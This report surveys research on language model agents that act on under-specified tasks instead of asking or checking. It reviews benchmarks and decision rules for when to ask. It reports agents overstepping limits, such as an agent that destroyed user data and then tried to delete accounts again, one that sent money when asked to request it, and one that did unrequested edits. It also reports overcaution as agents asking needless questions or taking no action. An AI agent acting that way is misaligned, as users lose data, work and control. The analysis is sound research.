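# Measuring how often language model agents commit prematurely to under-specified tasks

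## What does it mean for an agent to commit too early?

A language model agent is a language model that acts by using tools. It can edit files, run commands, search the web, book travel or send messages, and each step depends on what the previous one returned. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions, tools and permissions, so the same model can behave quite differently in two products. A session is one continuous piece of work with a user. A turn is one user message and the agent's response, which may take dozens of steps. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps.

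An agent commits prematurely when it guesses and acts where it should have held off. People seldom tell an agent everything it needs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the departure time and how many layovers the traveller will accept. An agent with an incomplete task can ask the user, or look for the missing information in files, earlier messages or a database. It can also state an assumption and carry on in a form that the user can easily check and reverse, or it can guess and act. Guessing is not always a mistake, and the companies that build agents want a good deal of it. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the world. Measuring how often agents commit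 prematurely therefore requires a criterion for when they should hold off.

One real case shows why it is hard to tell when an agent has committed too early. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who was building a page of trending memes and asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, where more memes load as the reader moves down the page. When the developer asked, with some irritation, how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need because the page already had infinite scroll pagination. Tang and colleagues class this as a misreading of the developer's intent, caused by an underspecified instruction, and give the damage as extra effort and lost trust.

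Programmers use "pagination" for both designs, so the agent did something that the wording allowed. The developer never said "I wanted page buttons"; Tang and colleagues infer it from the follow-up question. The inference is a good one, but most evidence about what users meant is indirect in this way.

### Which gaps count

A task is under-specified when its wording and the available context leave open more than one materially different result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself, as when a phrase has two meanings wherever it appears. Under-specification depends on both the request and its context, so the same request can be incomplete in one setting and clear in another. For example, "Could we paginate?" leaves little open in a project where every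 other list already has numbered pages.

She and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do, but it takes the instruction as permission to pay. They call this interpretation-level misalignment, meaning that the agent commits to one of several open readings and executes it without asking for clarification. They consider an action sound if the context supports only one interpretation. That standard is sensible for a guardrail on payments but seems too broad for counting failures. Nearly every task leaves something open, even if it is only the name of a variable or the order of two paragraphs, and nobody wants to be asked about those.

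A consequential gap is missing information that would change the right result, that the agent cannot find in the available context, and that is worth asking the user about. From here on, premature commitment means taking a consequential action based on one reading of a task while a consequential gap is unresolved. A consequential action is a step that changes something the user cares about and takes effort to undo. Sending an email qualifies, while opening a file does not. Editing code falls somewhere in between, depending on how much work the user must do to restore the old version.

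### Three failures under one name

Researchers attach the word "premature" to at least three different things, and a count that mixes them would be hard to use.

Committing too early here mainly means acting without information that only the user has. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, warning that premature tool actions under vague instructions can lead to irreversible mistakes. The pagination case is an example, provided that nothing in the project showed which design the developer preferred.

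An agent can also act before inspecting files or data that hold the answer. In another session from Tang and colleagues' collection, a developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote one for a function that normalises years. The test failed because it expected 1961 and the function returned 1936. The agent could have found the missing fact in the function's code, without asking the user. Tang and colleagues label the cause "premature action", which they define as acting before gathering enough information about the current state of the project. Their code for an underspecified instruction is therefore a much closer measure of agents failing to ask than their code for premature action.

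Failures to look deserve a separate count from failures to ask because the remedy is different. An agent could eliminate failures to look by reading more, without asking the user anything, and a question in such a case would only give the user work that the agent could have done. The two failures can be hard to tell apart in practice, since an agent that never looked cannot know whether the answer was there. A case still counts as a failure to look if the answer was within the agent's reach, whether or not the agent knew it.

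The remaining sense concerns how an agent reasons over time. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) study agents that settle early on one interpretation and keep to it for the rest of the run. They reserve "premature commitment" for settling that prevents useful revision, and they caution that their measure, taken from the model's internal states, detects stability, not correctness. An agent can settle early on a fully specified factual question, with no user to consult and nothing at stake in any single step. It can also delete the wrong folder on a guess and admit the error a moment later, which is premature commitment in the main sense without persistence. Both can occur together, as when the developer asked how to reach the next page and the agent defended infinite scroll instead of reconsidering what "paginate" had meant.

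Two other failures can look like committing too early. One is breaking an explicit instruction. She et al. describe a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel money instead. The instruction was clear, so the agent had no need to ask a clarifying question. The other is doing extra work that nobody requested. A developer in Tang et al.'s data asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent changed the document's aspect ratio, although the developer had asked only for an explanation and, it turned out, wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Tang et al. attribute this to scope overreach, meaning that the agent knew what the developer wanted done and did more. They also label the episode a misreading of intent, which is fair, since the agent had assumed that landscape was a fault.

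A single session can contain more than one kind of failure, so each action needs its own label. In one case, an agent helping a developer add passwordless login changed a cloud configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data. After an angry complaint, it attempted a change that would have deleted the user accounts again. Tang and colleagues label the whole episode a constraint violation, which clearly fits the second attempt. But on their own description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible, so the first loss looks more like a failure to check, or to ask, before an irreversible step.

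### When a guess is a mistake

Whether a gap is worth a question depends on what a wrong guess would cost and what the question would cost. Write *p* for the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *C* for the cost of a wrong guess, and *q* for the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*

and otherwise act. Suppose that the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, that a wrong guess means 30 minutes of rework, and that a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time. Guessing costs 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, against 2 for the question, so asking wins. If the chance of error is only 5%, guessing costs 1.5 minutes on average and acting wins, even though one user in twenty will lose half an hour. The break-even chance is *q*/*C*, which is 2/30 here, or about 6.7%. All the minutes in these examples are illustrative.

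The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea in decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong and colleagues apply it to what they call the clarify-or-commit choice, in which the agent holds beliefs about what the user wants. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best action now. The agent asks the question when its value exceeds its cost. If there is a single gap and the answer always settles it, the best action now loses *p* × *C* on average and the best action after the answer loses nothing, so the value of the question is *p* × *C*, which gives the rule above.

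Interface designers met the same problem long before language models. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. At a low probability LookOut did nothing. At a middling one it asked, and at a high one it went ahead and filled in an appointment. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the two places where the best option changes are the thresholds. Setting the lines for asking and acting equal gives the upper threshold:

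*t* = [*u*(ask, wrong) − *u*(act, wrong)] ÷ {[*u*(ask, wrong) − *u*(act, wrong)] + [*u*(act, right) − *u*(ask, right)]}

Here *u* is the utility of an option, and "right" and "wrong" refer to the agent's guess about the user's goal. In the example, asking a question takes 2 minutes whether the guess is right or wrong, acting on a right guess loses no time, and acting on a wrong one loses 30 minutes. So *t* = 28/(28 + 2), or about 93.3%. The agent should act only when it is at least that sure of its guess, meaning that the chance of a wrong guess is no higher than the 6.7% break-even.

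That threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong guess wastes 5 minutes, the agent may act when it is 60% sure. If it wastes ten hours, the agent needs to be about 99.7% sure. An instruction such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% confident" will therefore make the agent ask needless questions when little is at stake and guess recklessly when a lot is. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in two versions, one about animals and one about medical diagnoses, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal. When the penalty per question was low, their value-of-information method scored 14.14 units of utility, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they found by tuning. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current ones, but the argument against a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the model.

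In the pagination case, suppose that replacing infinite scroll with page buttons takes the developer ten minutes of explaining, waiting and checking, and that answering "page buttons or endless scroll?" takes half a minute. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%, and it is hard to see how the agent could have been 95% sure. If the interruption really takes two minutes, the break-even rises to 20% and the case becomes arguable. It was probably a premature commitment, though a minor one.

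### Irreversible steps

In the examples so far, *C* was the time lost to rework, which makes sense only when rework is possible. Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, *C* is the value of the file. With a 5% chance of error, acting was the better choice when *C* was 30 minutes. If the file is worth ten hours of work, the expected loss from guessing is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes, against 2 minutes for asking the question. Asking is now the better choice, even though the wording of the request and the agent's understanding of it are the same.

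OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, similarly tells agents to minimise "expected irreversible costs" from a misunderstanding when a user's goals are unclear. In one example, a user wants an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to offer a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving does not change the agent's chance of picking the wrong emails, but it makes the mistake easy to undo.

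Acting on an under-specified request is less likely to be premature when the user can easily correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting at each turn. In one setting, the agent's answer ends the conversation. In another, the user can reply to a wrong answer with a correction, which tells the agent what the user meant. When correction was possible, the system often estimated that asking first was no better than acting and letting the user correct any mistake. So the same under-specified request may warrant a question before a public release but not before a rough draft.

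### When the answer does not settle the matter

The simple rule assumes that the answer correctly supplies the missing information. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt to a particular user, proves a version for answers that are sometimes wrong. If a mistaken decision carries a loss of 1 unit, the agent should ask when its chance of error is greater than the loss from asking plus the error rate of the answer. In the running example, the loss from asking is 2/30 of the loss from a mistake, or about 0.067. An agent with a 20% chance of error should ask only if fewer than about 13% of answers are wrong. The theorem does not establish how accurate real answers are, as the paper notes.

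An agent can ask a question and still not get the information it needs. The question may be too general to draw out the missing fact. When Deng and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, they had to use a simulated user that revealed details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. With a more forthcoming one, the model could earn its reward by asking something generic. Users also misread questions or reply in a hurry. Some don't know what they want until they see a version of it, so no question beforehand would have worked, and a quick draft is the better way to find out.

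The burden of a question needs to be estimated just as carefully, because it includes more than the time it takes to type a reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research on human-computer interaction showing that recovering from a badly timed interruption also takes time and effort. Waiting for an answer can be worse still. If an agent working overnight stops at one in the morning to ask about a file format, the whole night's work may not get done.

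Asking about several gaps in one message takes less time than asking about each separately. A task might have ten independent gaps, each with a 5% chance of an error that takes 30 minutes to rework. Each gap carries only 1.5 minutes of expected rework, so none justifies a 2-minute question on its own. Together they carry 15 minutes of expected rework and a 40% chance of at least one error, so a single 5-minute message covering all ten is worth sending. In the *Model Spec*'s example of a business trip to London, the agent replies with one summary of the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 limit and the payment account, and asks for corrections before booking anything. An assessor who examines gaps one at a time could miss cases where the agent should have sent such a message.

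### Four awkward cases

An agent that must choose between two databases to delete, and has no way of telling which one the user meant, commits prematurely even if it picks the right one. The missing information is consequential, the deletion is irreversible, and the agent has no better reason to choose that database than the other. The user loses nothing in this case and may never find out that the agent guessed.

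A reversible draft that states its assumption usually falls outside the definition. In the pagination case, the agent could have put infinite scroll on a separate branch of the code and opened its message with "I took this to mean endless scroll; say so if you want page buttons". The developer could then have corrected it in one line. Horvitz recommends a related tactic, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a suitable week and left the rest to the user. The exception is weaker when the assumption is on the fourth screen of a long summary, where users are unlikely to see it, or when the draft takes an hour to review, which makes it laborious to reject. It no longer applies once the agent builds five more pieces of work on the assumption before the user has had a chance to see it.

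A user who says "use your judgment" has agreed to accept any reasonable result for the choices that phrase covers, so the agent no longer has a single right answer to miss. The phrase also shows that the user finds questions burdensome. But it rarely covers everything. Someone who lets an agent choose a hotel has not agreed to pay four times the usual price for a room. OpenAI calls the boundary a scope of autonomy, an understanding shared by user and agent about which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The agent may guess within that scope, but at its edge the cost rule applies as before, with full force for anything irreversible.

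The last case is a user who changes their mind. A developer asks for infinite scroll, gets it, dislikes it and asks for page buttons. The agent did what the user wanted at the time, so it didn't fail, but the complaint may read the same as one from a developer whose intent the agent had misread. This is common, at least in programming. Tang and colleagues note that developers refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. This also casts some doubt on the pagination case, because the developer may have had no particular design in mind and discovered a preference for page buttons only after seeing a page without them.

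### Judging the decision and recording the outcome

In each of these cases, the verdict depends on what the agent could have known when it acted. An assessor who goes by results will fault some good decisions and miss some bad ones, possibly many. Suppose a wrong guess still wastes 30 minutes, asking still takes 2, and the agent guesses on all of 200 tasks. In 100 of them the chance of a wrong guess is 5%, so the agent is right to guess every time, even though about 5 guesses go wrong. In the other 100 the chance is 20%, so the agent should have asked every time, even though only about 20 guesses go wrong. Counting bad outcomes gives about 25 failures, which include about 5 good decisions and leave out about 80 of the 100 bad ones.

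"Knowable" information includes the earlier messages, the project's written instructions and any file the agent could have opened with reasonable effort, even if the agent read none of them. Otherwise, an agent could excuse a bad guess by remaining ignorant. It excludes whatever the user revealed afterwards. An assessor who has already seen the user's angry reply will tend to judge the correct reading more obvious than it was.

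The outcome should still be recorded separately, since a user who lost a day's work was harmed whether or not the guess was reasonable. Separating the outcome from the quality of the guess also shows what a given method can detect. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only when the developer visibly objects, and their validation step discards claims that an agent "should have asked first" where no such objection appears. This is a defensible choice for a study of friction that developers experienced, and it keeps the labeling model's assumptions about how agents should behave from determining the results. However, it misses cases where an agent should have asked but happened to guess correctly.

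A weakness of judging by what was knowable is that someone has to estimate *p*. One reviewer may put the chance of misreading "paginate" at 10% and another at 40%, and neither can prove the other wrong. The disagreement doesn't affect the verdict when both estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point. This will often be the case for irreversible actions, whose break-even point may be well below 1%. When a mistake would do little harm and asking would be moderately disruptive, the verdict can depend on the reviewer, and "unclear" is a more accurate label than a forced yes or no.

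### The objection from too many questions

One could object that this encourages agents to ask too many questions, and that an agent that asks about everything fails its user just as one that never asks does. Some evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues attached a separate questioning model to an agent that handled retail and airline tasks. Before training, that model stepped in about 4.2 times per task, and the average success rate was 14.9%, compared with 15.4% when no questions were asked. After training, it stepped in 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. In tests on household planning, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied more of the user's preferences than a policy of always asking, by around 6%, although the quality of the questions, as well as their number, may explain part of that gap.

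The rule already accounts for the burden of asking. When the expected harm from guessing (*p* × *C*) is less than the burden of a question (*q*), the agent should guess rather than ask, so guessing on trivial points doesn't count as a failure under the definition, however often the agent does it. This holds only if *q* is realistic. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Users with that habit give less reliable answers (a higher answer error rate, in *CAPTURE*'s terms), so each needless question also makes later, important questions less useful.

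The objection does expose a problem with counting only premature commitments. A developer could reduce that count to zero by building an agent that stops at every step. Any estimate of how often agents guess when they should ask therefore needs to be paired with an estimate of how often they ask when they should continue, measured in the same sessions and under the same penalties.

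## What do agents do when tests leave out information they need?

To test whether an agent asks questions when it should, researchers need to know what information the task is missing, so they usually remove it themselves. They take a complete task, delete a fact from the instructions and check that the deletion changes the results. They then give the agent a tool to question a simulated user, usually a language model that has been given the deleted fact. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring) now use this procedure. They differ in how much they remove, how they check the removal and how strongly they encourage the agent to ask, and their results also differ a lot.

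### How to remove a fact

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in the most detail in *LHAW*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and they started from three existing benchmarks. Agents answer requests by combining outside tools in MCP-Atlas, do office work at a simulated software firm in TheAgentCompany, and fix real problems in large codebases in SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers kept only tasks on which the agents of the time could succeed, or at least get about halfway, with full instructions, so a later failure was more likely to come from the missing information than from the difficulty of the task.

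A language model next split each set of instructions into removable pieces of four types. A goal is what the agent should produce, such as a particular file. A constraint is a rule or limit, such as a budget. An input is a source of data, such as one database among several, and context is background knowledge, such as whom "the team" refers to. The same model scored every piece for criticality, meaning how badly the task would go with a wrong value, and for guessability, meaning how easily the agent could recover the value on its own. Both scores take the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and together they rank the pieces:

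priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one payroll task, the agent has to read a file called april-attendance-data.csv. Using the wrong file would ruin the payroll, so criticality is 1. The agent might well find the right file by listing the folder, so guessability is 0.5, which makes the priority 0.5. The required name of an output file gets a priority of 1 because only the user knows it. The priority formula closely resembles *p* × *C* from the cost rule. Criticality corresponds to *C*, the harm from a wrong guess, and one minus guessability corresponds to *p*, the chance of making one. The formula has no term for the burden of asking a question.

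Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks by deleting it or by replacing it with vague or generic wording. One task told the agent to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue and gave the colour code. After deletion, the instruction only says to change the background colour. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version for "an appropriate color". With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, the share of office tasks completed in at least one of three independent attempts (pass@3) was 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents tend to make a confident assumption about a phrase like "the file", but more easily notice when information is missing altogether. The pattern may not be general. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which covers several models and harnesses, agents with an unclear goal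 succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. The comparison is loose, though, because a vague phrase is not quite the same as one with two meanings.

The last step is to run agents several times on each altered task, or variant. If every run fails, Pu and colleagues call the variant outcome-critical. If some runs succeed and the runs end differently, it is divergent. If all the runs end in the same success, it is benign, because the agent evidently worked out the missing information. They also discard variants in which the deletion created a different but complete request. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves an instruction that an agent can follow exactly and still get no credit.

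Of 233 deletion variants of the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The released benchmark uses only deletions of one or two pieces of information. It has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. Pu and colleagues chose these proportions.

The result of this check depends on which agents run it. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 passed 0% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants labeled outcome-critical, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45%, so nearly half of these gaps were not critical for Sonnet. GPT-5.2 also passed 100% of the divergent and benign variants, which suggests that the labels were based on its own runs. If so, part of its improvement on the outcome-critical variants, from 0% to 71% when it could ask a user, may come from retrying tasks it had failed by bad luck.

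People can check the tasks instead. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) turned 750 short programming problems into 2,250 under-specified ones, three from each. Three senior engineers judged whether each version was unsolvable without assumptions and whether it read like a natural request, and about 12% were discarded or rewritten. Human judgments don't depend on how a particular model's runs happen to turn out, but reviewers can misjudge what an agent would work out by itself.

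### How much asking recovers

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 passed all of the original tasks, 47% of the altered ones when it had nobody to ask, and 78% when it could ask. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 100%, 42% and 74%. Most of the loss came from the outcome-critical variants, where Opus 4.5 passed 14% without a user and 70% with one. It passed 90% of the benign variants without a user.

Pass@3 favors agents that guess, because only one of three attempts has to succeed. An agent with a one-in-three chance of guessing the missing value would pass about 70% of the time without asking for it. The 47% therefore includes some lucky guesses, and a user whose agent gets one attempt would see fewer successes.

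How often the agents asked depended on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of MCP-Atlas trials and 79% of office trials, but in only 11% of code-repair trials, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked about code. GPT-5.2 asked in more than 80% of trials on all three benchmarks. Asking raised its pass rate on code from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% on the original tasks. It was partly sensible for Sonnet to ask so rarely about code, since it could work around many of the gaps. But on the 31 outcome-critical variants, it passed only 48% with a user available, compared with 96% with full instructions.

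GPT-5.2 also asked more needless questions than Gemini 3 Flash. Among the trials in which each model asked questions, a judge model labelled 38% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's as over-clarifying.

A single sentence in the prompt changed how many questions the agent asked. In 300 trials on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions under the original prompt, 266 when the prompt described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive it should not disturb. The answers raised the average share of intermediate goals reached by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor prompt and 16.7 with the executive prompt. The 142 extra questions under the supervisor prompt added about 9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 under the executive prompt. This would be expected if the agent asked about the important gaps first.

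### Asking on request and noticing the need

An agent can score well when a user is available without noticing that information is missing, because its instructions may have told it to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested noticing missing information separately from using a user's answers. It used GPT-4o to summarise 500 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, which human annotators had checked for completeness, leaving out the important details. In the Full setting, the agent got the original issue. In the Hidden setting, it got the summary and no user. In the Interaction setting, it got the summary and a simulated user who had the original issue and the locations of the files to change.

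The study is best known for a gain of "up to 74%" from interaction, compared with the Hidden setting, where the agent has the same summary and nobody to ask. This must be a relative gain, not 74 percentage points, because no model resolved as many as 74% of the issues with a user's help. A model that went from resolving 20% of issues to about 35% would show a gain of that size. Even with interaction, every model performed significantly worse than in the Full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

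In these runs, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a prompt that told the agent the user was holding back helpful details and required it to ask for them. The gain therefore measures how much the answers help an agent that has already been told it needs them. Without such a prompt, the models hardly ever asked.

A second experiment comes closer to testing judgment, because the agent received either the full issue or the summary, without knowing which, and could choose whether to ask questions. Under a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81%, Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97% and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them. The strongest instruction, which said that the agents' success depended on having every detail, cut these misses to 18% for Sonnet 4, 10% for Sonnet 3.5 and 66% for Haiku 3.5, but did not help Qwen.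 Under the same instruction, Sonnet 3.5 also asked questions on 36% of the complete issues, up from none, and Llama did so on 93%. Only Sonnet 4 clearly improved at both asking when information was missing and not asking when the issue was complete.

These miss rates are probably somewhat too high, because the experiment counted only questions asked in the first three steps of a run. An agent that explored the code for ten steps and then asked a good question would count as a miss. Some agents also guessed well. Given a vague summary of a problem with two-digit years in web dates, Qwen recalled the published internet standards, assumed that the existing cutoff was wrong and wrote a correct fix. Whether that guess was premature depends on whether the standards settled the matter. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that prior exposure to the data could also explain some such successes.

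### Gaps that appear partway through the work

In practice, an agent often discovers what it doesn't know only after it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reproduce this. It uses 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which an agent turns a plain-English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Trained annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing values, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without giving a threshold for "quick".

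Each task had to meet two conditions. When the reference models had no way to ask questions, they could complete it at most 5% of the time, so guessing rarely worked. When given all the answers, at least one model had to complete it close to 90% of the time, so the task was feasible. A side experiment confirmed that agents can discover most gaps only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

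Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions as well as its results. Blocker recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves with a relevant question. Ask precision is the share of its questions that are relevant to some blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, each resolving one of five blockers, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by flooding the user with questions.

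| Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, with a tool for asking | Blocker recall | Ask precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models rarely asked questions. Gemini found nearly as many blockers as Claude, but almost two-thirds of its questions did not address a blocker. On the software tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2% of the blockers, and pass@3 ranged from 1.3% to 9.4%.

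Pass rates understate how often agents ask for missing information, because a task counts as passed only if the agent resolves every blocker. An agent that resolves each of four blockers independently with a probability of 61% would resolve all four in about 14% of runs. Given three runs, it would do so at least once about 36% of the time. Claude's pass rate of 39.3% is close to that, so it is roughly what one would expect from an agent that misses about four in ten blockers. Recall is a better measure of how often agents skip a needed question.

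### Default settings and tuned instructions

These runs used SWE-agent, a research harness whose prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. Most programmers use commercial products instead. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) summarizes the earlier results as a pass@3 of 80–90% when agents had full information and about 30% at best when they had a tool for asking. Trinh and colleagues then ran HiL-Bench tasks in several newer harnesses. With default settings, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reached a pass@3 of 3%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 7%. Both products have their own tool for asking the user, but the agents made little use of it. Trinh and colleagues attribute this partly to harnesses that discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation. On that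 account, some of the failure to ask reflects how the products were designed rather than the model's judgment.

Trinh and colleagues next added written guidance on when and how to ask, reminders in the system prompt and a second tool for asking. The best version for each agent took Claude Code from 3% to 15% and Codex from 7% to 53%. Codex reached 53% with instructions that it must ask or it would fail, which raised its average from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7. The same approach got Claude Code only to 12%. Claude Code responded better when they removed an exception that had let it skip a question if it believed the codebase held the answer. The new rule was that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough".

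That rule would work poorly in most real projects, where the code often does contain the answer. This never happens with HiL-Bench's blockers, because the annotators made sure that the answers exist nowhere in the agent's environment. Pass@3 therefore rewards the stricter rule and doesn't penalize needless questions. The rise to 53% shows that Codex could ask when pushed, but it's weaker evidence that Codex had learned when to ask.

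The figure of about 30% is now out of date. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59.0%. The scores appear to be pass@3 over both kinds of task. They aren't comparable with those in the April paper, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but had 24% in the earlier account. Within the leaderboard, the best score has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6.

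In the same table, GPT-5.5 scores 39.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 41.7% when run in SWE-agent. In their default commercial harnesses, these models had scored 7% and 3%. The two sets of runs may not cover exactly the same tasks, but the gap is so large that the harness and its instructions probably account for at least part of it.

Some of the recent progress could come from training aimed at this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. According to Scale AI, its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks. Two hundred of the 300 HiL-Bench tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. The leaderboard alone doesn't show how far the improvement extends to other kinds of gaps.

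### What happens when an agent must ask more

One simple remedy is to require the agent to ask more questions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this in October on 171 database query tasks with an average of 3.6 annotated ambiguities each, using Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent and the simulated user. When they told the agent to ask 2 questions before submitting its query, 64.9% of the queries returned the right result, compared with 88.9% when they told it to ask 10.

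That is a large gain, but Li and colleagues chose the 171 tasks from a set of 300 because the agent could solve them once it had all the clarifications, so the gain would have been smaller on the full set. Later questions also helped less than early ones. At the ten-question setting, the agent asked on average 4.8 questions that matched an annotated ambiguity, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. If a question takes the user 2 minutes, as in the earlier illustration, the additional questions are worth asking only when a wrong query would waste more than about an hour.

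When the agent could decide for itself whether to ask questions, it asked 2.3 on average and got 74.3% of its answers right. Its prompt warned twice, in capital letters, that a wrong query would cost the company millions of dollars and get the agent fired. More than half of its correct answers came from runs in which it did not ask about every ambiguity. Li and colleagues call these ungrounded successes. The agent may have had good reasons for its interpretation in some of these runs, but a test that checks only the final answer would count them all as fully resolved.

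Failing to notice the gaps doesn't fully explain why the agent stopped early. When Li and colleagues had it list its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers it became confident and moved on to the query without asking the rest. It did slightly worse when given all the information about the database in advance, asking 2.0 questions and reaching 69.6% accuracy. The extra reading seems to have made the agent more confident without supplying the missing information, which only the user could provide.

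Their remedy was to keep the planned questions in a list outside the model's conversation and to block submission until the agent had asked or deliberately dropped each one. The agent then asked an average of 4.2 questions and got 81.3% right. On a second set of 225 tasks, accuracy was 67.1% with or without the list, but the agent made fewer unchecked assumptions. The share of those tasks in which it wrote a correct query but left an ambiguity unasked fell from 35.6% to 19.1%.

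### Acting before looking

Only one of these studies, *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports a premature action rate, and the rate measures a different failure. In that study, the agent can get the missing information with its own tools. For example, an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge can look up whether the charge is a duplicate, whether it qualifies for a refund and how much it was. Knowing these facts about another charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match. In this report's terms, an agent that skips these checks has failed to look.

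Lin and colleagues measured the rate on 131 tasks that call for a single consequential action, which they define as any tool call that changes the state of an application or has an outside effect. They counted the runs in which the agent attempted such an action, and the rate is the share of those runs in which its first attempt came before it had completed the required investigation. They ran each task three times, computed the rate for each round and averaged the three. They tested five models, each in its family's own harness and in a shared one called Inspect.

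| Model | Premature action rate, own harness | Premature action rate, Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% |

Excluding runs with no action affects the results most for GLM-5.2. Among runs where it acted, it acted too early 66.9% of the time in its own harness and 46.3% in Inspect. But it took no action in 37% of Inspect runs, compared with 1% in its own harness. Across all runs, acting too early fell from 66% to 29%, while doing nothing rose by almost as much. Every task called for an action, so doing nothing was also a failure, and GLM-5.2's overall failure rate barely changed.

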